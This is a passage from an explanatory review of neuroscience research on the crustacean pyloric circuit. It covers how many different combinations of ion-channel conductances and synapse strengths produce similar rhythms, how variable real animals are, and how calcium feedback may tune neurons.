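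In a commentary in the same journal, *Multiple routes to similar network output*, Hooper (2004) took the modelling to suggest that networks can tune their properties to many different combinations with very similar results. However, the search did not include a tuning process. It showed that many combinations work, but not that animals use them. Nowotny and colleagues later questioned whether real circuits differ as much as the models do.

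### Why the average of working circuits can fail

In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) tested whether measuring each conductance in several animals and averaging the values gives a good model when many combinations work. They used simulated neurons, for which they knew every conductance exactly. They built 2,000 model STG neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired bursts that contained a single spike, and they treated these as if they were the same identified neuron in 164 animals.

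They then built a neuron with the average conductances of the group. It fired three spikes per burst, unlike any neuron in the group. Of 500 further neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, only 28 per cent fired a single spike.

Two conductances explain most of this result. To fire a second spike in a burst, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to produce it and enough delayed rectifier potassium conductance to bring the voltage down after the first. A shortage of either limits the burst to one spike. On a graph with sodium on one axis and potassium on the other, the single-spike neurons therefore form an L with one arm along each axis, and their average falls between the arms, where there are no single-spike neurons.

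Suppose a neuron fires one spike per burst if its sodium conductance is below 100 units or its potassium conductance is below 30, and fires more otherwise. Neuron A has a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20. Neuron B has a sodium conductance of 50 and a potassium conductance of 100. Both fire one spike per burst, A because its potassium conductance is below 30 and B because its sodium conductance is below 100. A neuron with their average conductances, 225 for sodium and 60 for potassium, is above both limits, so it fires more than one spike per burst.

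The limits in this example are invented, but A and B have the sodium and potassium values of two of the 164 model neurons. Golowasch and colleagues also show a model neuron close to the average of A and B, with values of 229 and 60.2, that fired several spikes per burst. Its other three conductances also differed, so it is not an exact test of the example.

The L appears only when each neuron's sodium value is plotted against its own potassium value. Neither the sodium values nor the potassium values of the 164 neurons fell into two separate groups, so a graph of either one alone would not reveal it. Physiologists often measure one current in one set of animals and another current in a different set, so they could easily miss the problem.

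Averaging sometimes works. When the researchers separately averaged the neurons that fired two, three, or more spikes per burst, each average neuron fired the same number of spikes as the neurons in its group. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, accepts that means often describe the individuals behind them, but warns of another way they can mislead. If one group of people activates one brain area during a task and another group activates a different area, the average scan will show both areas, although nobody used both. In that case the remedy is to separate the groups. The 164 neurons have no groups to separate, and only joint measurements reveal the pattern.

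### Inferring the whole family from a recording

The 2004 search covered a coarse grid, with a handful of strengths for each synapse and only 16 model cells. Searching a finer grid quickly becomes impossible. A model with 31 conductances and only five values for each would have 5³¹ circuits, or more than 10²¹.

Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, avoided the grid with a method known as simulation-based inference. It rests on Bayes' rule,

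p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ).

Here θ is a parameter set and x is a list of measures from a recording. The prior, p(θ), gives the range of values that the researchers consider possible beforehand. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that a circuit with parameters θ would produce the measures x. The posterior, p(θ | x), is the probability of each parameter set given the recording, and it is high throughout the family of sets that fit. Researchers can rarely calculate the likelihood for a detailed circuit model, but they can run simulations instead:

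1. They draw parameter sets at random from the prior.
2. They simulate each circuit and calculate the measures of its output.
3. They train an artificial neural network to estimate, from the measures alone, which parameter sets could have produced them.
4. They enter the measures from a real recording, and the network returns an estimate of the posterior.

Gonçalves and colleagues applied the method to the three-cell pyloric model, which has 31 parameters (eight conductances in each cell and seven synapses). They added electrical noise to the cells and used 18 measures from a recording of one *C. borealis* ganglion. As in the earlier search, many conductances could take almost any value in the allowed range.

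To see how the solutions were arranged, they then looked for a route between two very different parameter sets that both reproduced the recording. They found one that passed through other working sets, and the rhythm hardly changed along it. These two solutions therefore belong to one connected region, although a single route doesn't prove that all the solutions are connected. When the researchers moved off the route in the most sensitive direction, the rhythm soon broke down.

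The parameters can vary widely, but only some combinations of values work. When the researchers drew each of the 31 values independently from its own working range, the resulting circuits rarely produced a pyloric rhythm.

Across the whole family, most pairs of parameters showed almost no correlation, which made it hard to see from pairs why the combinations mattered. The researchers therefore took one working circuit, fixed 29 of its parameters and asked what values the other two could have. Those values usually fell in a narrow band, and the two parameters were often strongly correlated. The researchers repeated this for 500 circuits, and the correlations were often similar across circuits.

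A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose 31 parameters vary equally, and the only requirement is that they add up to a fixed total. Across all solutions, the correlation between any two parameters is −1/30, too weak to notice in most data. But if 29 of them are fixed, any increase in one of the remaining two requires an equal decrease in the other, so their correlation is −1. A cell may therefore still need to match two conductances even if an experimenter finds no correlation between them across animals.

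The strongest correlations were between conductances in the same cell. In all three cells, for instance, a larger I_A went with a larger I_H. This makes sense because the two currents have opposite effects on the timing of a cell's rebound. It also agrees with experiments in which forcing PD and LP neurons to make more I_A channels increased I_H.

The method's main drawback is that it needs many simulations. According to Vetter and colleagues, the 2020 study needed 18 million. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, repeats the analysis with 3 million and averages the results of five separately trained networks.

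Vetter and colleagues reduced the number to 50,000. They used TabPFN, an artificial neural network that had already learned to fill in missing values in tables of made-up data, and did not train it any further. They gave it a table of simulated circuits, with parameters and measures in the columns, and asked it to predict the parameters behind a real recording. It predicts one parameter at a time and takes the earlier predictions into account:

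p(θ | x) ≈ q(θ₁ | x) × q(θ₂ | θ₁, x) × … × q(θ₃₁ | θ₁, …, θ₃₀, x),

where q is TabPFN's estimate. This order of working preserves the dependence between parameters that independent draws destroy. The researchers started with 5,000 simulations and added 1,000 in each of 45 rounds, choosing new circuits from the region that looked most promising. By the end, about 99 per cent of the circuits they drew produced voltages that they could measure, compared with 1 per cent at the start.

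The comparison with 18 million somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the 2020 network could analyse any new recording without further simulations, whereas the 50,000 simulations were focused on one. Even so, a calculation that once required a lot of computing now takes fairly little. Both methods still depend on the model, so if the real circuit has a current that the model lacks, they will find parameter sets for a circuit that differs from the real one.

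### From spike times to a population of neurons

Physiologists often have even less data than the voltage measures in these studies, because electrodes outside the cells record only when each neuron fires. Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, developed a method for this case and tested it on two models, one of them an STG neuron.

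Their method uses the same three numbers that Fyon's gait controller adjusts, which summarise a neuron's currents on fast, slow and very slow timescales. An artificial neural network estimates the slow and very slow values from the spike times, and the researchers set the fast value so that the neuron is active without input. The program then picks most of the conductances at random and solves for the rest so that all three numbers match these values. Each random choice gives another neuron with a similar firing pattern.

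The STG model has so many solutions because it has eight conductances and the method imposes three conditions, which leaves five conductances free within limits.

Brandoit and colleagues trained the network on 1 million simulated neurons. It distinguished bursting from steady firing in 99.83 per cent of cases, and the full method produced populations of matching neurons within milliseconds. Conductances often differed severalfold within a population.

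The spike times contain no information about the voltage between spikes, so the reconstructed neurons can differ from the original there. When a neuron fires steadily, several combinations of the slow and very slow values also give the same spikes, and the network cannot identify the correct one. The method also assumes that the researcher already knows which types of channel the neuron has and how they behave. Because the training neurons received no input, the method reconstructs single cells and does not yet recover a pyloric circuit, in which each cell's spikes depend on the others.

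### Which combinations matter

A circuit can tolerate large changes in some directions and almost none in others. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, measured this difference in a model of the pyloric circuit with 20 channel parameters. They scored each circuit by how closely its period, or the share of the cycle for which a cell fired, matched a target. Near the best parameter set, θ*, the score F is approximately

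F(θ) ≈ F_max − ½ Σ H_ij × (θ_i − θ_i*) × (θ_j − θ_j*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of parameters. H is a table, called the Hessian, of how sharply the score falls when parameters i and j change together. Mathematicians can convert such a table into a set of independent combinations of parameters, each with one number, its eigenvalue, that gives its effect on the score. A combination with a large eigenvalue is stiff, because a small change does a lot of damage. One with a small eigenvalue is sloppy.

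For example, let x be the change in an inward conductance and y the change in an outward one, and suppose the loss of score is

50 × (x − y)² + 0.005 × (x + y)².

Increasing x alone by 0.1 raises the error by about 0.5. Increasing both x and y by 5 also raises it by 0.5, because the difference between them stays at zero. The difference is the stiff combination and the sum is the sloppy one. Neither conductance is stiff or sloppy by itself, because the effect of changing one depends on how the other changes.

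In this example the two eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000, so the tolerable changes differ by the square root of that, 100. In the pyloric model, Bauer and colleagues found eigenvalues spanning a factor of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations of parameters could vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same loss. The eigenvalues were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the combinations that mattered and those that did not.

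They conclude that variation in a system's parts is no evidence against evolution having brought it close to its best performance. If performance barely depends on most combinations of parameters, those combinations will vary even in a nearly perfect circuit. But the calculation applies only near the best parameter set, and they scored one feature of the rhythm at a time. A circuit that had to match all 15 lobster measures would probably have more stiff combinations.

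In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* (2024), Fyon, Franci and colleagues generated many models of a single STG neuron that burst in a similar way, and examined which combinations of conductances varied most. Four combinations accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation. They would have accounted for 50 per cent if all eight conductances had varied equally and independently, so the variation was concentrated in some directions but far from confined to one.

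The largest combination accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation and was close to a uniform scaling of all the conductances. Scaling keeps their ratios the same, and the ratios largely determine the firing pattern. But scaling changes how the neuron responds to other cells. If every conductance doubles, the same injected current moves the voltage only about half as far. Two neurons can therefore burst alike in isolation but respond differently to the same synapse.

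Most of the remaining variation came from changes in conductance ratios whose effects cancelled out. The conductances of two channels with opposite effects on the slow timescale, such as slow calcium and I_A, tended to rise together, whereas if two channels had similar effects, one conductance tended to rise as the other fell. Scaling pushes every pair of conductances towards a positive correlation, while this compensation between similar channels pushes some pairs towards a negative one. Together, the two effects may explain why experimenters have reported positive, negative and absent correlations between conductances.

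### Cells compared with synapses

In all 100 model circuits that Fournier and colleagues built, the rhythm survived random changes to the synapses better than random changes to the cells. The way they found and tested those circuits affects how widely this result applies.

Fournier and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm rather than a grid search. It penalized each circuit for departing from a target rhythm of one cycle per second, in which PD fired for 20 per cent of the cycle and LP and PY for 25 per cent each. The algorithm started with 1,000 random circuits and kept and recombined the better ones for 300 generations. They repeated this process to produce 100 circuits with low penalties. Such algorithms can miss some of the parameter sets that produce the rhythm. When Gonçalves and colleagues tried one on a single model neuron, its best solutions clustered in small regions of the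 full range. Repeating the search from new random circuits, as Fournier and colleagues did, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The 100 circuits nevertheless varied. Calcium-dependent potassium current contributed almost nothing to PY's activity in one circuit but made a clearly visible contribution in another, although the two rhythms were similar.

To disturb a circuit, the researchers multiplied each conductance by

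1 + δ × r,

where r was a random number between −1 and 1, and δ set the maximum change. At δ = 1, a conductance could end up anywhere between zero and twice its original value. A program that had learned from 1,200 labelled examples then judged whether each result was still pyloric. It was wrong in about 2 or 3 per cent of cases, and the researchers discarded circuits on which it performed badly.

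These trials changed far more cell conductances than synaptic ones, but another part of the study gives a fairer comparison. In two of the circuits, the researchers changed only two conductances at a time, over the same range from zero to double. The table shows the share of that range in which the rhythm stayed pyloric.

| Pair changed | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium and delayed rectifier potassium in one cell | 49 to 58 per cent | 52 to 61 per cent |
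| Two synapses | 62 to 94 per cent | 83 to 88 per cent |

The synapses were still more tolerant, though in one case only slightly. The unequal number of parameters therefore does not explain the whole difference. The comparison covered only two circuits and used the two largest conductances in each cell, which may be the most sensitive. A comparison of all the pairs in all 100 circuits would be more convincing.

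The shapes of the working regions also differed between cells and between circuits. In the first circuit, LP's starting values lay close to the edge of its working region, so a change that would not disrupt the rhythm in PD or PY could stop it in LP. In the second circuit, LP's values lay farther from the edge. The most sensitive cell therefore varied between circuits, and an experimenter who identified it in one animal could not expect it to be the same in every other.

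### What a wiring map leaves open

In the model used for the 2004 search, a perfect wiring diagram would not determine the circuit. If all seven synapses are present, four have four possible strengths each and three have five, and there are 150 combinations of cells. That gives 4⁴ × 5³ × 150, or 4.8 million circuits with the same diagram, many of which do not produce a pyloric rhythm.

A researcher who knew only the diagram could not work out the rhythm, and knowing only the rhythm would not be enough to work out the complete diagram either. Some of the circuits that passed all 15 tests had one or more synapses with a strength of zero, so circuits with different diagrams can produce the same rhythm.

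Also knowing the exact strength of every synapse would narrow the possibilities to 150, one for each combination of cells. That would still not determine the output, since circuits with identical synapses ranged from a normal rhythm to continuous firing in LP. If the comparison by Fournier and colleagues holds for the real ganglion, the missing information about the cells matters more than the synapse strengths. They expect similar results in other rhythmic circuits but say the analysis needs repeating for the cortex and hippocampus, where many synapses are excitatory.

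Wiring maps are still useful despite these counts. The modellers could not have started without the diagram, which shows the seven synapses they had to consider. It also limits the possibilities enough that a recording can do much of the remaining narrowing. Gonçalves and colleagues needed the wiring, a model of the channels and one recording to find the family of circuits that fit.

Every model in the family reproduces the normal rhythm, but the models can respond differently to a drug, a modulator or the loss of a synapse, and some keep working when warmed while others do not. To predict how a particular animal's circuit will respond, a researcher therefore needs to know where its parameters fall within the family.

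Measuring each conductance separately may not be precise enough to show whether the circuit works, even if each value looks accurate on its own. In the two-conductance example, the circuit could tolerate an error of only about 0.1 in the difference between x and y. If a researcher measured x and y with independent errors of 1 unit each, the error in their difference would be about 1.4, or 14 times the tolerance. Recording how the intact cell responds to injected current could be more informative, because the response depends directly on how the cell's conductances combine.

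## What measurements in individual animals show

A model can show which combinations of conductances would produce a pyloric rhythm, but not which of them crabs and lobsters have. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues raised this objection in *Models wagging the dog* (2007), in response to the search of 20 million circuits by Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004). They asked whether animals build their circuits to a fixed blueprint or with parameters that vary widely between individuals, and questioned whether a database of models was an adequate way to find out. After comparing the search with their own experiments and models, they concluded that the question was still open. Selverston, a co-author, had complained in 1980 that models of pattern generators relied on too many assumptions.

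### The case for tight regulation

*Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network* (Szűcs and Selverston, 2006) had provided the main experimental support for the objection a year earlier. If the PD neurons of different lobsters have very different amounts of I_A, and each neuron compensates with different amounts of other channels, then blocking I_A completely should leave the remaining channels unbalanced and make neurons that used to fire alike fire differently.

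Szűcs and Selverston used the drug 4-aminopyridine to block I_A in 12 preparations from Pacific spiny lobsters. The drug sped up the rhythm by an average of 53 per cent, from 1.56 to 2.37 cycles per second, and reversed the shape of PD's bursts. PD normally fires faster and faster until its burst ends, but without I_A it started fast and slowed down, as LP normally does. To measure the shape, they subtracted the number of spikes before the fastest point of the burst from the number after it, then divided by the total. The average changed from −0.30 to 0.28, but the standard deviation across animals was 0.06 both before and after the drug.

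They also used picrotoxin to block the fast glutamate synapses and atropine to block the slow acetylcholine ones. Each drug shifted LP's phase in a consistent direction. They compared 11 measures of the rhythm before and after each of the three treatments, and the differences between animals did not increase significantly in any case.

Szűcs and Selverston added that neuromodulators change several currents at once and still affect different animals in much the same way, which would be surprising if the underlying cells differed greatly. Making and running channels also takes energy, so they expected neurons to develop towards an efficient set of values. They limited this argument to compact circuits, and thought that networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons probably vary more.

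They accepted that reports of three- to fourfold differences in potassium currents might be accurate, and did not argue that all lobsters are identical. But no measurement showed nearly as much variation as the models, in which a conductance could differ eightfold between similar neurons, or a synapse could be present in one circuit and absent in another.

The comparison of spreads is fairly weak evidence, because a real increase can go undetected in a small sample. In 4-aminopyridine, the standard deviation of one measure of LP's phase more than tripled, from 0.028 to 0.093, but the increase was not statistically significant. Most of the other spreads, however, changed little.

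The experiment also cannot detect conductances that vary together. Suppose one neuron has three conductances of 10, 4 and 6 units, and another has 20, 8 and 12. They fire alike because the ratios are the same. If a drug blocks the first channel, the first neuron is left with 4 and 6 and the second with 8 and 12. The ratio is still the same, so the two neurons will probably respond alike, although every conductance differs twofold. The drug experiments are good evidence against large independent differences between animals, but not against large coordinated ones. Researchers have to measure several conductances in the same animal to find those.

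### Currents and RNA in the same neuron

In 2006, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder published measurements of potassium currents in LP neurons of *C. borealis*. They used voltage clamp, in which an amplifier holds a neuron at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. They also counted copies of messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions for making a protein such as an ion channel. Three potassium currents and the RNA for their channels varied two- to fourfold between crabs. For two of the channels, including the one that carries I_A, neurons with more RNA also had more current.

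The amount of RNA for the I_H channel differed three- to fourfold between crabs but, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, matched closely in the two PD neurons of each crab. If the differences between crabs were mostly counting errors, the two neurons of one crab should have differed about as much.

Schulz and his colleagues extended the RNA counts in 2007. Levels varied up to fivefold, as *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* summarises, but the RNA for certain pairs of channels rose and fell together, with different pairs in different cell types. For example, *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila* notes that RNA for the sodium channel was correlated with RNA for a potassium channel called Shab in gastric mill neurons, but in no other cell type examined.

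### Synapses, currents and the rhythm

In *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters* (2009), Goaillard, Schulz, Marder and Adam Taylor compared differences in synapses and channels with differences in the rhythm. The table gives the average and spread of their main measurements.

| Measurement | Crabs | Average | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
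| Pyloric period | 69 | 0.90 s | 18.8 per cent |
| Synapse from AB to LP | 22 | 97 nS | 32.5 per cent |
| Synapse from PD to LP | 22 | 57 nS | 40.5 per cent |
| Both synapses combined | 22 | 154 nS | 18.9 per cent |
| Largest I_MI in LP | 15 | 3.19 nA | 38.6 per cent |

The period differed far more between crabs than within them. Over 137 cycles in one crab, the standard deviation of the period averaged 1.5 per cent of the mean. I_MI varied almost sixfold.

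AB and PD inhibit LP at nearly the same moment, so an electrode in LP records their combined effect. To separate them, the researchers used the fact that current through the AB synapse reverses at about −70 millivolts and current through the PD synapse at about −90. The combined current reverses at

E = (−70 × g_AB − 90 × g_PD) / (g_AB + g_PD).

The more PD contributes, the closer E is to −90 millivolts. Across the 22 crabs, E ranged from −72.7 to −85.2 millivolts, so PD supplied about 14 to 76 per cent of the combined conductance. This helps explain why Marder and Eisen got a different result in every experiment when they used picrotoxin to measure the two contributions.

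Crabs with a strong synapse from PD tended to have a weaker one from AB, with a correlation of −0.46. The standard deviation of the two synapses' total strength was 29 nanosiemens, compared with about 39 if they had varied independently. Goaillard and his colleagues suggest that crabs might regulate the two synapses together. But part of the correlation could come from the method, because any error in dividing the total between the synapses makes one seem too strong and the other too weak.

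LP fired later in the cycle in crabs with a stronger synapse from PD (a correlation of 0.77). This fits with PD's inhibition fading more slowly than AB's. An earlier study of spiny lobsters found the opposite, perhaps because the species or the experimental design differed.

LP also fired later in crabs with more I_MI, with a correlation of 0.75. This is surprising, because I_MI excites LP and should make it fire earlier. The researchers' explanation is that crabs with a strong PD synapse also have more I_MI, which makes up for part of the extra inhibition. The two were indeed correlated, at 0.56. If this were the whole explanation, crabs with equally strong PD synapses should show the expected effect, with more I_MI going with earlier firing. The published correlations allow a rough check. With the synapse held constant, the correlation between I_MI and LP's phase is

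(0.75 − 0.77 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.77²) × (1 − 0.56²)) ≈ 0.60.

Larger I_MI is still correlated with later firing. Errors in measuring the synapse could account for some of this, and the three correlations come from samples of different sizes, but the explanation is probably incomplete.

The researchers also compared the rhythm with RNA from 11 LP neurons. Cells with more RNA for the I_H and I_A channels started firing after a longer delay in seconds, but not at a later phase of the cycle. In PD neurons from eight crabs, RNA for the I_A channel rose with the rhythm's period. The correlation was at least 0.82 whichever PD neuron they used from each crab. This fits I_A's role in delaying bursts. With so few animals and so many pairs of measurements, some of the weaker correlations could be due to chance.

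### How correlations limit the variation

If two conductances each vary fourfold and are independent, any value of one can occur with any value of the other. If they are perfectly correlated, each value of one occurs with only one value of the other, and the possible pairs form a line on a graph instead of filling an area. For two quantities with bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of r shrinks the area that most animals occupy by a factor of

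√(1 − r²).

In PD neurons, RNA levels for the I_A channel and a calcium-dependent potassium channel had a correlation of 0.92. The combinations found in crabs therefore cover about 39% of the area they would cover if the two levels varied independently. The correlation of −0.46 between the AB and PD synapses limits their combinations much less, to about 89% of the area they would cover if they varied independently.

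In LP, the RNA levels for I_H, I_A and two other potassium channels were all strongly correlated with one another. A crab with more of one therefore tends to have more of the others. Szűcs and Selverston could have missed this kind of coordinated difference when they blocked a single channel. *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* describes evidence that coordinated channel levels may help a neuron keep its characteristic behaviour while its individual channels vary.

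Finding a correlation does not show that the circuit needs it. Two genes might share a control mechanism, so that their RNA rises together whether or not this helps the neuron. Goaillard and his colleagues point to a set of model LP neurons that behaved like real ones even though their conductances were not strongly correlated. Feedback rules could produce the measured correlations, but the measurements alone cannot show whether such rules exist.

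### Circuits built from living neurons

Dynamic clamp, which Martinez and colleagues used to give LP artificial synaptic input, lets experimenters change a conductance in a living neuron instead of looking for an animal with a different one. It can also join two living neurons into a circuit, as *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* (2022) describes for two GM neurons. One electrode in each neuron records its voltage, and a second injects current calculated by a computer. The conductance of each artificial synapse depends on the other neuron's voltage, and the computer updates the currents thousands of times a second.

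The experimenter chooses the maximal conductance and so knows it exactly. With a suitable choice, the artificial current can also cancel a natural one. *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* (2025) analyses recordings from 11 spiny lobsters in which experimenters used this method to weaken, cancel or reverse the synapse from LP to PD. However, the current enters only at the cell body, and it does not bring in calcium as a real calcium channel would, so it cannot reproduce effects that depend on calcium.

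Andrew Sharp and colleagues used the technique in the 1990s to turn two GM neurons into a rhythm generator, as *Blue plaque review series* recounts. They gave each neuron an artificial I_H and an artificial synapse that inhibited the other. The neurons then burst alternately, because each rebounded after the other inhibited it.

In 2010 Rachel Grashow, Ted Brookings and Marder used the same approach to test whether real neurons with different properties can produce similar circuit output. They took DG, GM, LP and PD neurons from crabs and measured six properties of each, such as its resistance to current and how fast it fired when excited. These properties varied two- to sevenfold within each cell type. They then connected each living neuron to the same computer-simulated neuron so that the two inhibited each other. For each living neuron, they tested every combination of seven synaptic strengths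 and seven amounts of artificial I_H, for a total of 49 hybrid circuits.

For each neuron, some of these combinations produced similar activity, even though the neurons' own properties differed. This supports the modelling result using real cells, so it doesn't depend on guesses about their channels. But the experimenters chose the artificial conductances, so the result shows that suitable combinations exist but not that crabs arrive at them. The hybrid circuits also had only two cells and did not produce a pyloric rhythm.

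In 2009, Grashow and Marder had already published work that used hybrid circuits, built from pairs of GM neurons, to study modulation. They added serotonin or a drug that mimics acetylcholine. Both substances made the circuits burst faster on average, but some circuits slowed down. This weakens Szűcs and Selverston's argument from neuromodulators, because a varied population can have a consistent average response even when a few individuals respond the opposite way.

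### How far to trust the measurements

Szűcs and Selverston pointed out that errors in voltage-clamp measurements could exaggerate the differences between animals. An electrode in the cell body controls the voltage poorly in distant branches, so two neurons with the same channels but different shapes can give different readings. The voltage at which I_MI peaks also seems to depend on how researchers measure it. Goaillard and his colleagues found an average of −14 millivolts in LP, whereas earlier experiments in Marder's laboratory had put the peak between −50 and −40 millivolts.

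Counting RNA avoids this problem because the count does not depend on a neuron's shape or on how well an electrode controls its voltage. But RNA counts have other errors. For example, losing part of a sample would lower the counts for every channel and create false correlations between them. This would tend to happen in every cell type, so it would not explain why sodium and Shab RNA were correlated only in gastric mill neurons. The agreement between RNA and current in the same LP neurons is stronger evidence that much of the variation is real, because the two methods share few sources of error.

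Inserting an electrode can tear a neuron's membrane and let current leak through, but this damage is a smaller concern for some of the measurements. Goaillard and his colleagues recorded each rhythm before putting an electrode into any neuron. They then calculated the synaptic conductance by subtracting the lowest conductance in the cycle, and I_MI by subtracting a recording made before they applied the peptide. Both subtractions cancel out a steady leak, but they might not cancel out the effects of other damage.

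Removing the ganglion from the animal could matter more, because it cuts off the normal supply of neuromodulators. *Neuromodulation independently determines correlated channel expression and conductance levels in motor neurons* (2012) concludes that neuromodulators regulate the correlations between channels, in both RNA and protein. Removal might therefore alter the correlations researchers want to measure. A neuron's recent activity can also change its currents. In IC neurons, potassium currents depended partly on how active the cell had been and how long experimenters had stimulated it. Some differences between crabs may therefore be real but temporary.

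The amount of RNA for a channel is an imperfect measure of how many working channels a cell has, because the cell may not turn all of the RNA into protein or put all of the protein into its membrane. It also doesn't indicate the voltage at which a channel opens. Anwar and colleagues found that, for several potassium currents, this voltage and how sharply the channels responded to voltage changes varied considerably between LP neurons. Cells can change these properties by chemically modifying finished channels. But the researchers had no second method to confirm the variation, so some of it may be experimental error.

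Nobody has measured every parameter in one animal. Even the simplified three-cell model has 31 conductances, and Goaillard and his colleagues measured only a few of the quantities needed to describe one crab fully. One measurement often rules out another. Physiologists usually isolate a current by blocking others with drugs, and in Szűcs and Selverston's experiments the effect of picrotoxin did not wash out. Researchers have to remove a neuron to count its RNA. They therefore cannot yet put a full set of one crab's measured values into a model and check whether it reproduces that crab's rhythm.

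### Features that vary little

Anwar and colleagues measured synaptic input and several channel currents in the same LP neuron in each of 19 crabs. They expected the two to compensate for each other, so that a crab with unusual synaptic input would have channels that offset it. They found no significant correlation between any feature of the synaptic input and any feature of the channels. With 19 animals, a correlation has to be about 0.46 or more to reach significance, so they could have missed weaker ones. Compensation that involves many conductances at once might also leave no single pair clearly correlated.

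They also found no correlation between LP's phase and the strength of its input from the pacemaker group. Goaillard and his colleagues had found that LP tended to fire earlier when its synapse from AB was stronger and later when its synapse from PD was stronger. The two results may be compatible, because these effects could cancel when researchers measure both synapses together.

The shape of the synaptic input varied a great deal between crabs. Two combinations of features accounted for 78 per cent of this variation, but they had little effect on LP's timing when Anwar and colleagues applied their artificial inputs. The combination with the largest effect on timing, which corresponds roughly to the share of each cycle for which LP receives inhibition, accounted for only 16.5 per cent of the variation.

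This supports part of Szűcs and Selverston's case, because the property that most affects LP's timing differs relatively little between crabs. Their doubts about the most extreme model circuits also remain reasonable, because both AB and PD inhibited LP in all 22 crabs that Goaillard and his colleagues tested, whereas either synapse could be missing in the models. But Szűcs and Selverston's broader claim, that conductances probably do not vary severalfold in the same type of neuron, is hard to reconcile with the measurements in crabs. Their experiments were on spiny lobsters, and conductances could vary less in that species. Comparing the same currents, synapses and RNA in both species, with the same methods, would test this.

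## How neurons find and keep a working combination

O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules*, point out that neurons replace all their ion channels over hours, days or weeks, yet must work reliably for the animal's whole life. If the LP neuron made slightly too few I_A channels every week, it would eventually fire at the wrong time. Inhibition from other cells changes LP's voltage, but LP cannot directly detect whether the circuit's neurons fired in the right order or whether food moved towards the gut.

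The leading explanation is homeostatic regulation, feedback by which a neuron adjusts its own channels to keep its activity near a target. Most versions use calcium as the measure of activity. Calcium enters through voltage-gated channels when a neuron fires, so a more active cell usually contains more of it. The cell changes its production of channels to raise activity when average calcium is below the target and to lower activity when it is above.

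### The calcium-feedback rule

In its simplest form, the rule for each type of channel is

dg_i/dt = k_i × (C_target − C),

where g_i is the channel's maximal conductance, C is the calcium concentration averaged over many bursts, and C_target is the target. The constant k_i sets how fast the cell changes that conductance. It is positive if the cell makes more of the channel when calcium is low, and negative if it makes less.

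Suppose a cell has one inward conductance, x, and one outward conductance, y, and its average calcium is x − y. The target calcium is 10. The cell starts with x at 12 and y at 10, so its calcium starts at 2. The constant k is 0.3 per day for x and −0.1 per day for y, and both conductances update once a day.

| Day | Inward, x | Outward, y | Calcium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
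| 1 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 15.84 | 8.72 | 7.12 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 16.70 | 8.43 | 8.27 | 1.73 |
| End | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

If the two rates swap sizes, the same cell ends with x at 14 and y at 4, and its calcium is again 10. The target therefore fixes the difference between the conductances, while the rates and starting values determine which of the many suitable pairs the cell reaches.

The rule works even if one conductance changes in the wrong direction. If k for y is +0.1, the outward conductance rises when it should fall, but x rises three times as fast, and the cell settles at 24 and 14. The rule would fail only if y rose at least as fast as x. O'Leary and colleagues tested this tolerance by choosing the rates and directions at random in a model with three conductances, and 62 per cent of the resulting models reached the target with reasonable conductances.

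### How production rates create correlations

Adding up the changes over time gives

g_i(end) = g_i(start) + k_i × S,

where S is the total gap between target and measured calcium, accumulated over the cell's history. All the channels in one cell share the same S. If a young neuron starts with almost no channels, the ratio of any two conductances at the end is therefore close to the ratio of their rates, k_i / k_j.

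If two channels have rates of 3 and 1, a cell that needs an S of 4 to reach its target ends with conductances of 12 and 4, and a cell that needs an S of 7 ends with 21 and 7. Both pairs lie on a line with a slope of 3. *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation* (O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, 2014) modeled cells that needed different amounts of S because their leak conductances differed. After 20 runs from random starting values, the other conductances varied severalfold but rose and fell together from cell to cell, and all the cells burst in a similar way.

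Different sets of rates produced different types of cell from the same seven voltage-gated channels, including cells that fired steadily, burst on their own or burst on rebound. This could explain why the measured correlations between channel RNAs differ across types of STG neuron. The model predicts that the slope of each correlation equals the ratio of the two production rates. When O'Leary and colleagues made this prediction, they knew of no one who had measured those rates in single neurons.

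Earlier modelers had struggled to allow the right amount of variation. In 1993 LeMasson, Marder and Abbott published a bursting model neuron that regulated itself through calcium, but it reached the same conductances from a range of starting points, so it could not explain why conductances differ between crabs. In 1998 Liu, Golowasch, Marder and Abbott allowed the conductances to vary much more. They also replaced the single measure of calcium with three sensors, because steady firing and bursting can produce the same average calcium. The sensors responded to single spikes, to the slow wave beneath each burst and to the long-term average.

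O'Leary and colleagues ran the 1998 model from 9,370 random starting points, and 86 per cent of the runs reached all three targets. When they reversed the direction in which two of the sensors regulated I_A, 77 per cent still did. They also built 2 million model neurons with random conductances and no feedback, and selected the 8,638 whose activity came close to the targets. Conductances were generally less correlated in these neurons than in the regulated ones. In the model, therefore, much of the correlation comes from the feedback rather than from what bursting requires. In crabs, shared control of genes remains another possible cause.

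### Recovery in culture

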